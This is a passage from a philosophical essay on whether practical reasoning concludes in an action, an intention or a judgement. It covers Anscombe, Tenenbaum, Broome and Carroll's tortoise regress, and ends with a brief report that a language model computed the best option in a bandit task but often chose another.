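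The essay also rejects the idea that premises compel anyone. According to Small, Anscombe thinks that logic cannot force a person to take the means to his ends, just as it cannot force him to believe what follows from his beliefs. This softens Aristotle's "must", but the two cases still differ. As the legal philosopher Joseph Raz insists, a man who accepts the premises of a valid deduction but rejects its conclusion has made some error, while the man who leaves the tripe because he has taken a pill has made none. Anscombe accepts the difference. She says that practical grounds require an action only when it is the sole way to the end, though they are still grounds when there are other ways. On her account, accepting the premises and not acting is often no failure, but it is one if the man still wants the end and knows of no other way to get it.

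### Does practical reasoning mirror theoretical reasoning?

Small agrees with the later Anscombe that practical reasoning is practical because of its use, but he disagrees that the same premises can serve both uses. One of her own examples supports him. A geometry student who wants to find the centre of a circle may know that the centre is the midpoint of a diameter. Anscombe adds a second thought, that constructing the perpendicular bisector of a diameter will give us the centre. The first thought proves the second, but only the second mentions an action. Small points out that a student who knew the first but not how to construct a bisector could not find the centre.

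He therefore writes the premises of practical reasoning as "doing A → doing B", where the arrow means that I can do B by doing A. The premises must also refer to something in front of the person. Small borrows a case from Anton Ford in which someone knows that cutting the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm a bomb, but can't tell which wire that is. Her knowledge is useless until she can think "this one". In the vitamin syllogism, the premise "Here is some pigs' tripe" identifies the thing in front of the person. On Small's account, perception and skill are part of practical reasoning, and the reasoning is incomplete until it reaches something the person can do immediately. Theoretical reasoning has no such endpoint, since a person can stop at any consequence she likes.

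Small goes further and claims that "I can do B by means of doing A" is true only if I know it. This is harder to accept, because a man locked in a room with a key under the mat can, in an ordinary sense of "can", get out by using the key, whether or not he has looked there. Small would say that he could get out if only he knew. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but the bomb case shows the need for perception without relying on that usage.

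Anselm Müller, a different philosopher from the Müller who writes on Aristotle's akratic, had already doubted in 1979 that practical reasoning mirrors theoretical reasoning. As Small reports it, his argument is that people reason about how to do something in order to do it, so practical reasoning is itself a purposeful activity, like the action it leads to. Its purpose can't come from a further piece of practical reasoning, because that would need another to give it a purpose, and so on. Müller concludes that a practical thought includes an awareness of what it is for. If he is right, the gardener's thought about soil includes this awareness from the start, rather than being a neutral thought that the gardener later puts to use.

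Small also holds that the person who draws a practical conclusion must be the one whose aim it serves. Anscombe had denied this in "Practical Inference", where a woman tells her subordinate that she wants a message to reach someone by four o'clock, and that it won't unless he takes it. She hands it to him and he goes. Anscombe thinks that he may draw the conclusion in action, "perhaps woodenly", without sharing her aim or believing her premises. Small replies that the man must have some aim of his own, such as keeping his job. If the means she named would not deliver the message on time, he would have to decide whether to follow her words or serve her purpose, and he could not decide that woodenly.

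Small's work helps explain why a plan can fall short of a practical conclusion, but it gives less support to the claim that the conclusion is the action. A bomb disposal officer who has found the wire, has the cutters in her hand and thinks "I can disarm it by cutting this" has everything that Small's premises require. But she hasn't cut the wire yet, and a defender of the intention view can say that her reasoning ends when she decides to cut it.

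### An action or a decision

Anscombe did not always insist that the conclusion of a practical syllogism is an action. In a 1974 comment that Alvarez quotes, she calls it "an action or decision". *Anscombe's Intentions* reports the philosopher Roger Teichmann's remark that she didn't seem to mind much whether people called the conclusion an action or its "verbalized form".

Alvarez thinks practical reasoning can conclude in either a decision or an action, depending on when the person is to act. If a woman reasons today about a trip next month, she concludes with a decision and carries it out later. If she reasons about what to do now, her deciding may consist in acting, so she need not decide first. A judgement such as "I ought to do this" is not the conclusion in either case, because a person can reach it without deciding or acting. If someone finds walking and cycling to work equally good,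 her reasons support each option without implying either, and Alvarez thinks that whichever she does will be a conclusion from those reasons.

Critics of the action view point out that a person may conclude her reasoning and only then discover that she is paralysed. Alvarez replies that decisions and actions are less separable than this suggests. If someone claims to have decided, meets no obstacle, does not change her mind and still does nothing when the time comes, her claim "comes under threat". That seems right, but other evidence can still make the claim credible. The man at the table may have ordered the tripe, turned down the fish and told his wife why. If he then left the tripe untouched, that would count against his having decided to eat it, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the other evidence.

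In *Practical Truth*, Anscombe (1993) seems to allow for such a man. She describes someone who is weak-willed but not wicked. He may have a true conception of what doing well is, and he is bad "only in his failure to act according to" his moral decisions. On this description, he has made a decision and not acted on it, like a shopper with the right list who reads "butter", knows what butter is, and puts margarine in the basket anyway.

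## The light switch and the dinner reservation: can reasoning end before the act?

People often decide to do something and then don't do it. Many philosophers think this refutes the action view, because if a person can reach a conclusion about what to do without doing it, the conclusion can't be the action. Clark (2001), in *The Action as Conclusion*, calls this by far the most common reason for rejecting Aristotle's claim, and argues that it fails. Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, also defends the claim, but first sets out the case against it in some detail.

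### The prowler, the alarm and the phone call

Tenenbaum's main example is someone who wants to read in his bedroom after dark:

- I want to read in the bedroom.
- To read in the bedroom, I must turn the light on.
- I turn the light on.

On the action view, the last line stands for the man's turning on the light, not for a sentence about it. This causes trouble if the light alerts a prowler outside. Following the American philosopher Donald Davidson, Tenenbaum assumes that flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one action under three descriptions. If the conclusion is the action itself, it shouldn't matter which description we use, so the man's reasoning also concludes in his alerting a prowler. But alerting a prowler plainly doesn't follow from wanting to read. An argument can fail when we replace one phrase with another for the same thing, but this doesn't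 solve the problem, because it is a fact about sentences and on the action view the conclusion isn't a sentence.

Suppose the man reaches for the light and hits the alarm switch by mistake. If his conclusion must be an action, it seems to be setting off the alarm, which would be a stupid thing to conclude from a wish to read. But his mistake was in how he reached, not in how he reasoned. A defender of the action view could reply that he concluded nothing, but this overlooks that he reached out because of something he had concluded. She could reply that his conclusion was flipping a switch, but a clumsier man would miss both switches. She could also reply that his conclusion was trying to turn on the light. But if trying requires him to move his arm, bad luck could prevent that too, and if it happens entirely in his mind, it is hard to distinguish from intending.

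Tenenbaum's other case against the action view involves a delay. Larry wants to go out for dinner and knows he has to phone the restaurant at 12:00 to reserve a table. At 11:45 he forms the intention to phone then. If he dies at 11:55, he never makes the call, but his reasoning seems to have been complete already.

The intention view can account for all of this. The man intends to turn the light on and doesn't intend to alert anyone. He can have that intention and still hit the wrong switch, and Larry can have his intention ten minutes before he dies. Tenenbaum notes that the judgement view has the same advantages.

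John Broome, a leading defender of the intention view, explains in *Practical Reasoning and Inference* how reasoning could produce an intention. He describes someone who intends to go to a conference and learns that she can't go unless she registers in advance. The intention and the belief together cause her to intend to register. Broome says this counts as reasoning only if she is following a rule that takes account of the kind of attitude she has as well as its content. She is probably following the rule that, from intending p and believing that if p then q, one may derive intending q. If she had merely believed that she would go, the same steps would have led her to predict that she would register. In English, "I shall register in advance" can express either the intention or the prediction.

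Broome holds that reasoning ends in an intention, because physical action also takes physical ability. "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us," he writes (quoted in Brunero, *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*). Fink (2013), in *What is (Correct) Practical Reasoning?*, adds that forgetfulness, depression or weakness of will can stop a person acting even when no outside obstacle does. He thinks that, on the action view, we can't distinguish someone who fails to act because she reasoned badly from someone who reasoned well but failed for another reason.

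### Tenenbaum's case against the intention view

Tenenbaum first limits the action view to unconditional conclusions, where practical reasoning properly ends. Someone may reason that no honest person gets rich just by chatting, that he is honest, and that he should therefore do something else if he means to get rich. This is reasoning about human ends, but its conclusion is conditional and does not settle what he will do.

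He then lays down two constraints. The first is that valid reasoning never leads from sound premises (true beliefs or appropriate aims) to an unacceptable conclusion, meaning one that no fully rational agent in a relevantly similar situation could accept. The second is that an agent who acts irrationally must be at fault somewhere, by forming a basic belief or basic aim irrationally, reasoning invalidly, or going through some other irrational process.

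He then applies these constraints to the bedroom example. Suppose the man knows that the light will wake his children, and he would much rather let them sleep than read. He still wants to read and needs the light, so both premises still hold, but an intention to turn on the light would go against his preferences. By the first constraint, the argument can't validly lead to that intention. At most it supports turning on the light if other things are equal. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the intention view, because its defenders can add the premise that other things are equal.

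Tenenbaum's next case is meant to show that this isn't enough. The children are away, but the man's computer is in his direct path to the switch. He could easily shove it aside, but that would wreck it. If he knowingly does so, he carries out his intention but acts irrationally. Nothing is wrong with his beliefs or aims, so by the second constraint the fault must lie in his reasoning. Tenenbaum infers that reasoning that stops at "I intend to turn the light on" stops too early, because it doesn't determine which ways of doing it are acceptable.

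This step has two gaps. The constraint allows for "another irrational process", and Tenenbaum excludes it only by saying that nothing unusual is going on in the man's mind. Defenders of the intention view can reply that carrying out an intention badly is such a process. In *The conclusion of practical reasoning*, Paul (2013) defends the view that practical reasoning ends in an attitude, such as an intention, towards a type of action. Brunero credits Paul with the point that an agent may be irrational in carrying out an intention without having reasoned badly.

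The other gap remains even if the man did reason badly, because he may have reasoned well about whether to turn on the light and then badly about how to cross the room. Similarly, a mathematician who has proved a lemma has finished a piece of reasoning, though she still has to prove the theorem.

Tenenbaum answers that no intention can cover everything that matters to how the man acts. If the man includes his route in the intention, he might still take that route and flip the switch with his mouth. He might also notice broken glass that he couldn't have seen from the door. If he instead intends to turn on the light in whatever way avoids bad effects that outweigh the benefit, he still has to work out which way that is. An intention is always general, while an action is a particular event with countless details. The reasoning behind the intention therefore justifies only some ways of carrying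 it out, so the man has more reasoning to do.

Theoretical reasoning doesn't face this problem. If it will rain heavily tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But a person who is justified in eating may not be justified in eating heavily, so Tenenbaum thinks justifying an action described in general terms doesn't settle whether a particular act that fits the description is justified. Anton Ford, from whom Small took the case of the bomb, argues in *On What Is in Front of Your Nose* (2016) that modern theories can't explain how practical reasoning reaches any conclusion, because they neglect the perception of particular things.

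According to Tenenbaum, the best response for the intention view is to give the man a new intention at every point where he could do something different. But Tenenbaum doubts that these intentions would be separate from the action. They would be aspects of the moving and reaching themselves, so the intention view would lose its main advantage, that reasoning could end without any action.

He also thinks that this response misdescribes skill. Two tennis players see that one side of the court is open, and both decide to hit a hard shot there. The beginner, who we imagine has unlimited time, works out the speed of the ball and the angle of the racket. The expert just hits the ball, and may not recognise afterwards that her racket was tilted down. If she misses, she has played a bad shot, but she hasn't deliberated badly. Yet she would have sent the ball elsewhere if a child had run onto the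 court, so she was in control of the stroke throughout. Tenenbaum concludes that she controlled it without forming further intentions.

This is his most persuasive example, and it makes a long series of little intentions hard to believe in. But if the expert didn't reason about the angle of the racket, his opponents could say that her reasoning only settled which shot to play and her skill carried it out. Paul says something similar about choosing between equally good means, and Brunero applies it to a driver facing ten equally good parking spots. On Paul's view, the driver just picks one, and that is no longer reasoning.

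Schwenkler, in *How Can There Be Reasoning to Action?*, disagrees. His cook has tofu, chicken and sausage in the fridge, finds the case for each about equally good, and starts on the chicken. She can still explain that she is making it for dinner and because it is healthy. So her action is reasoned, even though her reasons didn't show that chicken was better than sausage. A detective with three equally likely suspects, by contrast, can't just settle on the butler. Schwenkler seems right about the chicken, but his argument depends on the cook being able to give her reasons. The tennis player can't give reasons for an angle she didn't notice, and Schwenkler himself contrasts the cook's choice with the fine adjustments the brain makes to a movement.

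Tenenbaum does establish that deciding to turn on a light rarely settles everything that bears on how to do it well. To reach the action view from there, he has to assume that reasoning ends only when an agent has nothing of that kind left to settle. If that were so, intentions would be of little use. Brunero quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that people have little time to deliberate at the moment of action, so they need some way for earlier deliberation to affect what they do later. Someone who decides on Monday where to eat on Friday can stop thinking about it, even though she hasn't chosen a parking spot and may reconsider if the restaurant raises its prices.

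### His replies to the objections

Tenenbaum rewrites the conclusion of the bedroom example as "this particular action of turning the light on". If the premises justify that particular action, they justify it however we describe it, so "this particular action of alerting the prowler" is an equally valid, though less obvious, conclusion. He compares this to replacing a proposition in a proof with an equivalent one, so that only a skilled logician can see that the proof is valid.

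This answers the objection if the premises only have to justify the action. But Anscombe also wanted them to show its point, and wanting to read shows the point of turning on a light, not of alerting a prowler. Small notes that for her, the words that accompany the action, such as "so I'll go there", supply the description under which the premises show its point. A defender of the action view could combine the two ideas by saying that the conclusion is a single action, whose description matters for understanding why the man did it but not for whether he was justified.

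Tenenbaum returns to trying to explain the clumsy man's conclusion, which he says is this particular action of trying to turn on the light. By trying, he means the visible reaching and not something in the mind. This handles the alarm switch case, since the man did reach. But if his arm is suddenly paralysed, he doesn't visibly try either. Tenenbaum raised this difficulty himself when he set out the objection, and his only remaining reply is the one he gives for death, that an agent who dies before acting never reached the unconditional conclusion.

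That is also what he must say about Larry, and it is hard to accept. Larry hadn't decided which hand to hold the phone in, but he had decided whether to phone, whom to phone and when. Tenenbaum goes further and says that practical reasoning comes to rest "only when the action is completed". On that view, Larry was still reasoning when he picked up the phone and finished only when he had made the call. On Price's reading, Aristotle's cloak-maker reaches his conclusion before he has fetched any wool, so Tenenbaum puts the conclusion much later than Aristotle seems to.

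Tenenbaum considers a further objection that wanting to read and needing the light can't justify the action by themselves, because they wouldn't justify it if the man knew that the switch would electrocute him. He replies that the conclusion is this action, which carries no such danger, so it doesn't matter that the same premises wouldn't justify a different action of the same kind. This looks like a double standard, since he rejected the intention because of bad ways of carrying it out that the man might never choose. He defends this by saying that the intention, even on this one occasion, leaves those ways open, while a completed action leaves nothing open. This is true of any completed action, though, including one that the man finished reasoning about an hour earlier.

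### Clark, von Wright and the man who sets himself to act

Clark defends Aristotle differently, by separating what a person intends from her intending it, just as we can separate what a person believes from her believing it. When a man reasons about the weather, his conclusion is that it will rain, and we don't usually say that the conclusion is his state of belief. Likewise, when someone reasons to "So I'll make a cloak", his conclusion is what he intends, which is the action of making a cloak. He can therefore draw the conclusion and never make the cloak. Clark thinks this also explains Aristotle's "straightaway". To draw a practical conclusion is to settle on a course of action, so someone who settles on doing something now will do it now, unless something prevents or compels him. A person can also settle today on what to do tomorrow, so the account covers Larry's case too.

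The action has to be a kind of thing one can do, not a particular event. Clark considers the alternative, on which a woman who intends to write to a friend intends whatever act of writing eventually results. If she never wrote, she would have intended nothing, and if she did, she would have intended every detail of the letter the day before.

Tenenbaum objects that Clark's view is no longer Aristotle's, because Aristotle's man thinks the premises and walks, and doesn't merely represent walking. Brunero thinks the view also spoils the usual contrast between theoretical reasoning, which ends in a belief, and practical reasoning, which ends in an action. But the contrast survives if theoretical reasoning ends in the proposition believed, since a proposition is what one believes and an action is what one intends. Clark's real difficulty is that, as Brunero points out, a defender of the intention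 view could accept everything Clark says. Paul takes the conclusion to be an intention directed at a type of action, while Clark takes it to be the action at which such an intention is directed, so they seem to disagree about what to call the conclusion and not about what happens when someone draws it.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright looked for a conclusion somewhere between intending and doing. His early examples, as Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, recounts, were in the first person: I want to make the hut habitable, it won't be habitable unless I heat it, so I must heat it. His later schema describes the agent from outside:

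- A intends to bring about p.
- A considers that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
- Therefore A sets himself to do a.

"Sets himself" fits the man who hits the alarm, because he did set himself to turn on the light. But the phrase still describes something he does. Von Wright argued in *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972) that the schema, where it is logically conclusive, is a way of understanding behaviour. Its third line is therefore not a conclusion that A himself draws, and someone could accept the schema and still hold that A's own reasoning ended in an intention.

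*Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"* maintains that the third line follows from the other two if the time to act has come and the agent has the necessary skills, hasn't forgotten, and faces no physical or psychological hindrance. If he still doesn't act, we withdraw the claim that he intended to. It is then conceptually impossible for a man to sincerely intend to kill a tyrant, meet no hindrance, and do nothing. Von Wright himself thought it dogmatic to insist on this. His caution seems justified, because "psychological hindrance", like Aristotle's proviso, can easily be stretched to cover any failure to act.

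### Dancy, Fernandez and Audi

Jonathan Dancy gives the action view a different basis. For him, reasoning moves from a detailed conception of one's situation to the response that the situation most favours. That response is a belief in theoretical reasoning and an action in practical reasoning. Brunero reports that Dancy also takes reasons to act to be prior to reasons to intend. Nice weather, for example, is a reason to intend to take a walk only because it is a reason to take one. Raz quotes Dancy as writing that practical reasoning has "neither premises nor conclusion", which seems to mean that it isn't a kind of inference, though Dancy elsewhere speaks of its conclusions.

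This lets Dancy accommodate delay and interruption. He starts from central cases, in which the person acts, and counts anything similar enough as practical reasoning too. Someone who forgets or gets distracted has still engaged in practical reasoning, though an imperfect example of it. Brunero replies that this begs the question. He imagines promising to help his wife when a football game is over, then insisting that the post-game show is part of the game. He could call a game without the show imperfect, but his wife's complaint is that the show was never part of the game. Robert Audi similarly objects that the action view turns practical reasoning into a hybrid of reasoning and action based on reasoning.

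Patricio Fernandez argues for the action view on the grounds that any theory of practical reasoning must explain why such reasoning is subject to objective standards of correctness and why it is regularly connected with action. He thinks the judgement view explains only the standards, while the action view explains both, because on that view an agent's reasoning "has not concluded until she acts". This secures the connection only by definition, and it leaves unexplained why people who have worked out what to do usually do it. Brunero also doubts that judgements are so far from action. A belief that I ought to buy a can of tomatoes can lead me to find the right aisle and pick a can, just as an intention can.

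Audi holds the judgement view, and so does Joseph Raz, who also uses the argument against the action view to challenge Broome. If reasoning can be complete when the arm doesn't move, Raz argues, it can also be complete when no intention forms. Weak-willed people often judge correctly, perhaps after faultless reasoning, that they should do something, but don't form the intention to do it. Brunero grants that moving from such a judgement to an intention may not be reasoning. But someone who intends to go to a party and believes she must drive up 27th Street to get there hasn't finished reasoning until she intends to drive that way. Brunero concludes that practical reasoning can end in either a judgement or an intention.

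### Larry at noon

Suppose Larry lives. At noon he has the phone in his hand, he still wants dinner, and nothing is stopping him. He says "so I'll ring them now", puts the phone down, and can't say why.

On Broome's view, if Larry's words expressed an intention, he finished reasoning and then failed to do what he intended. The same words could instead have been only a prediction, in which case he had been reasoning about what would happen and hadn't yet concluded anything about what to do. Audi would say that Larry's reasoning was complete once he judged that he should ring, whether or not he went on to intend to. Clark can agree with Broome that Larry formed an intention and failed to act on it. He would add that the conclusion was the action Larry intended, ringing the restaurant, which Larry didn't do.

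Tenenbaum and Fernandez have to say that Larry never reached his conclusion. Dancy would call this an imperfect case of practical reasoning. On von Wright's schema, Larry's inaction is evidence, but not proof, that he didn't intend to ring.

Raz remarks that it would be odd to ask a weak-willed person when he is going to finish his reasoning. It would be just as odd to ask Larry, who has nothing left to work out. Dancy is willing to say that such a person's reasoning is incomplete, but adds that nothing requires people to complete their reasoning. Yet if Larry still wants his dinner and knows that making the reservation is the only way to get it, he has gone wrong somewhere, and further reasoning won't correct the mistake.

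## Carroll's tortoise: does an agent need a premise telling it to take the means?

Larry wants dinner and knows that he has to phone for a table, but he puts the phone down without calling. Perhaps his reasoning lacked a premise that philosophers call the instrumental principle, the requirement that people either take the means they believe necessary to their ends or give up those ends. If Larry had merely overlooked this principle, a reminder should get him to call. A short dialogue that the logician Lewis Carroll published in 1895 gives a reason to doubt that a reminder would work.

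### The Tortoise's notebook

The characters come from a paradox by Zeno of Elea, who argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because he must first cross an infinite series of distances. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, begins just after Achilles has done it. Achilles is sitting on the Tortoise's back and explains his success with the Latin tag "solvitur ambulando", meaning that the problem is solved by walking. The Tortoise offers him another race, in which each distance is longer than the last, and has him write three lines in his notebook:

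- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes a reader who accepts A and B but doesn't accept the hypothetical "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles grants that this reader is not yet logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as such a reader and force him, by logic, to accept Z.

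Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical, and they write it down as C. The Tortoise accepts it but points out that he could still fail to see that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. They write that down as D, and he accepts it too. Achilles says that logic will now force him to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so they add it to the notebook as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

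Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write in their introduction to the dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to the paradox he published the year before. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

Achilles loses when he grants that a reader who hasn't accepted C is free to reject Z. *Constructivism and particularism* calls this concession foolish. A and B entail Z by themselves, and C is only the claim that they do. If the argument were incomplete without C, then the argument with C added would be incomplete without D, the claim that A, B and C entail Z, for the same reason.

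The Tortoise refuses to apply modus ponens, the rule that takes a reasoner from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) draws the minimal lesson that accepting this rule merely as another premise won't help him, because he would then have to apply a rule to that premise too. *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* (Engel, 2004) lists Charles Peirce, Bertrand Russell and Gilbert Ryle among the philosophers who responded to the puzzle this way.

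### The guest on the windowsill

John Broome's example of a hotel guest is a good practical counterpart to Carroll's tortoise. The guest knows that the building is on fire and that she can escape only if she forms the intention to go through the open window. She intends to live, but she sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach her.

Before blaming the guest, we need to be sure that she has violated the instrumental principle, because people can seem to violate it when they haven't. The Stanford entry gives three examples. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that she will cause pain, but she doesn't have to intend the pain to get the tooth out. A new doctoral student doesn't yet have to intend to file the paperwork that will be required years from now. The guest has none of these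 excuses, since there is no other exit, she won't go through the window without intending to, and she has to decide now.

Suppose a firefighter at the top of a ladder tries to reason with her. He can see that she wants to live and that she knows about the window, so he supplies what seems to be missing:

- (P1) Anyone who has an end and believes that some means is necessary to it should take that means or give up the end.

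She agrees. She adds that she has no intention of giving up her life, so she should go through the window. She goes on singing. The firefighter decides that she must not have seen what accepting P1 involves, and he tries again:

- (P2) Anyone who accepts P1, and sees that it applies to her, should do what it requires.

She accepts P2 and sees that it applies to her. It also requires her to go through the window, as she cheerfully points out. The firefighter has one more try:

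- (P3) Anyone who accepts P1 and P2, and sees that they apply to her, should do what they require.

She accepts this as well. He could go on to P4, but each new premise only gives her another way to reach the judgement that she should go through the window. She had already reached that judgement after P1, but she hasn't responded to it.

Unlike Carroll's Tortoise, who won't even accept Z, she is a competent logician and correctly infers what she should do. On the judgement view, which Audi and Raz hold, her practical reasoning ended with that inference, and the firefighter is wasting his time because more reasoning would not help.

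The firefighter might give up on premises and try to give her another motive, which is how the Stanford entry presents the practical regress. He persuades her to adopt the further end of doing whatever instrumental rationality requires. Going through the window is now necessary to two of her ends. But her trouble is that she doesn't take the means to her ends, and the new end is just another one. If he persuades her to adopt a third end, that of taking the means to the second, she still won't go through the window, because she won't take the means to the third end either.

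### What fills the gap?

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, thought that the missing item was a skill. In his version, a pupil understands an argument's premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this along with the premises and still can't see it, so the teacher adds another hypothetical, and so on. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason", Ryle writes (quoted in the blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument*, 2012). For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to get from some facts to others, not knowing an additional fact. He makes the same point about chess. A player could memorise every rule and maxim a stronger opponent can think of, recite them on demand, and still play stupidly.

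Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the foundations of artificial intelligence, similarly concludes in *Created Already In Motion* that an argument cannot affect a mind unless the mind already has some process that takes it from premises to conclusions, just as a program cannot run on a rock.

Ryle's account fits his pupil, who can't take the step. It is less convincing for the Tortoise, who infers well whenever he needs to work out which hypothetical to demand next. The guest has presumably taken means to her ends all her life, including when she checked in at the hotel. She knows how to do it but isn't doing it, so a lack of know-how can't be the whole explanation.

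Simon Blackburn's *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995) gives the Tortoise a decision to make and draws a conclusion in the spirit of David Hume, who held that reason discovers truth and falsehood while passions move people to act. Blackburn argues that facts and reason together never determine what someone will do, and that deliberation can settle the will only with the help of something else that facts and reason don't control. This easily explains why the firefighter's premises don't move the guest. But the version with added ends is a problem for a simple form of the Humean view, because another desire doesn't move her either. A Humean has to say that some desires are effective and others aren't, which seems true but doesn't do much to explain why hers aren't.

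Hume also has difficulty faulting her, because he holds that an action is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief, and she has none. The Stanford entry concludes that he must deny either that such a case is possible or that the guest is being irrational. In their *Introduction* to a collection on practical reason, Cullity and Gaut (1997) add that the objection works even if no such case has ever occurred, since it seems obvious that a person in one would be irrational.

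Peter Railton used the regress in 1997 to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He argues that if she asks whether complying would advance her ends, she already shows a commitment to instrumental rationality. She also cannot treat that commitment as an end she might drop, because "on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours". The Stanford entry objects that she could instead regard it as a capacity she exercises on her ends, which would avoid the regress but still let her ask for a reason to exercise it.

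In *How to Engage Reason* (2004), Railton proposes a way to keep the regress from starting. Much rational behaviour is automatic. People trust their senses and memory by default, without first judging that this trust is deserved. Someone going downstairs in the dark puts her hand on the banister without consulting a principle about banisters. Railton extends this to desire, which he treats as a default trust that something is worth having. In *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (2017), Tanyi replies with T. M. Scanlon's idea that standing judgements about what counts as a good reason control even automatic behaviour. People don't usually have these judgements in mind, but anyone can ask what justifies them, and that question restarts the regress.

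Tanyi may be right that default trust leaves a demand for justification unanswered, but people can and usually do act before they have met that demand. So Railton's account still explains how someone can move from an end to a means without a premise that she should take the means. It doesn't explain what has gone wrong when she fails to make that move.

### Dreier and Korsgaard draw opposite conclusions

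James Dreier thinks the regress gives the instrumental principle a special status. Normally I can give you a reason to believe Q by getting you to believe P and "if P, then Q". This fails with the Tortoise, and likewise nobody can give a reason for acting to a person who refuses to reason from ends to means. Dreier argues that a person must therefore accept instrumental rationality to be receptive to reasons at all. In his 2001 paper he concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons", which would mean that reasons for action ultimately depend on what the agent desires.

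The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conclusion doesn't follow. Even if people must be disposed to take the means to their ends before they can respond to any practical reason, that doesn't determine which reasons there are. The parallel with belief also looks weak. The evidence may give me reason to believe something even if I am not disposed to infer it. Similarly, the fire seems to give the guest an excellent reason to leave, even though the firefighter can't get her to respond to it.

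Brunero argued in 2005 that the regress has a more modest explanation. Instrumental rationality is a commitment to combine having an end with taking the necessary means, so it can't also be one of the things combined. But other requirements of practical reason could have the same structure, so the instrumental principle may not be unique in this respect.

Christine Korsgaard argues against rationalists who treat the instrumental principle as a fact that people know and then apply to their conduct. As Tanyi sets out her argument, the agent can ask why she should apply this fact. The rationalist may answer that one of her ends is to take the means to her ends, and that applying the fact is a means to that end. But this answer only helps someone who already takes the means to her ends. People use the instrumental principle to apply what they know to what they do, so it can't be another piece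 of knowledge that needs something else to apply it.

Rationalists can reply that facts about what one ought to do are just facts that require action, so anyone who asks why she should act on them hasn't understood them. The Stanford entry describes this reply, which may well answer a philosopher who wants a justification. It doesn't help the firefighter, because the guest agrees that she should leave and never asked why.

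Korsgaard thinks a person is rationally motivated to take the means to her end only if she is moved by her own recognition that the means serves the end. Someone conditioned always to take the means to her ends might lack this motivation, because her behaviour would be merely an effect of her beliefs and desires. Similarly, if the heat made the guest jump out of the window by reflex, she would not have taken the means to her survival in Korsgaard's sense.

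Korsgaard's own solution is that willing an end includes committing oneself to the means, so no further premise has to supply that commitment. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she also argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless reason also requires some ends. Dreier infers from the regress that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate ones, while Korsgaard infers that instrumental reason can't stand alone. Both conclusions need a good deal of further philosophical argument, and the regress on its own doesn't favour either.

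Korsgaard's solution must explain how anyone can violate the instrumental principle. Immanuel Kant, whom she follows, wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Without that qualification, the guest's singing would prove that she never willed to live, and nobody could violate the principle. Korsgaard herself objects to the Humean version because a rule nobody can violate can't guide anyone. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay extends this objection to the principle in general, arguing that a genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can violate. He finds interpretations of the instrumental norm that pass one test or the other, but none that passes both.

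Kant's qualification is probably the best defence against this. If a person can will an end even when reason does not have decisive influence on her, the guest may have committed herself to leaving and be failing to honour that commitment. But saying that reason lacks decisive influence on her only describes her failure without yet explaining it.

### How much does the regress prove?

The regress proves that a reasoner must at some point move from what she accepts to what it supports without first accepting another premise that links the two. This applies to theoretical reasoning, as in geometry, as much as to practical reasoning about a burning hotel.

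An added premise can still help some agents. Suppose a man intends to write a book and believes he will never finish unless he works on it every morning, but has never connected the two thoughts. A friend tells him that he has to start getting up to write or give up on the book. She has stated the instrumental principle for his case, and it may well work because, unlike the guest, he can respond to such remarks. Scanlon's account supports this, because it holds that the general judgements a person accepts affect what she does even when she isn't thinking about them. Achilles had no reason at first to think the tortoise was unusual, so it was sensible to offer C, which a reader might have overlooked. His mistake was to keep adding premises after C had failed.

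The regress is also compatible with the instrumental principle being a true proposition. The Tortoise's C is true, and he accepts it. Cullity and Gaut compare the principle with modus ponens. Someone who accepts the premises of a modus ponens argument must draw the conclusion or abandon a premise, whatever she feels about the conclusion. Likewise, someone with an end must be motivated to take an acceptable means to it or abandon the end, whatever she feels about the means or the norm. Cullity and Gaut say that Bernard Williams accepted this norm as a condition for deliberating rationally, even though he thought that reasons depend on an agent's existing motivations. Such a condition can be true, and people can state it, teach it and criticise each other for violating it, without having to recite it as a step whenever they deliberate. Ryle was right that his pupil needed more than another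 truth, but the pupil did know the truth he was reciting.

The regress also doesn't settle whether the action view or the intention view is right. Carroll's version would end if the Tortoise simply believed Z, without acting. The Stanford entry states the practical version in terms of intentions, so the guest fails by not intending to go through the window. This fits well with Broome's account of reasoning, in which the person who registers for the conference follows a rule in forming her intention and doesn't need the rule as a premise. A defender of the action view can say that the step the guest must take without a further premise is climbing out, and no premise in the firefighter's series would settle which description is right.

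## A bandit task in which the model computes the best arm and pulls another

Schmied and colleagues tried to measure how often a language model works out what a rule requires and then fails to do it. They told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model that Google released in 2024, to write down a rule for choosing buttons, apply it to the record of its past presses, and press the button that the rule favoured. By their scoring, the model applied the rule correctly about nine times in ten but pressed the right button only a little over two times in ten.

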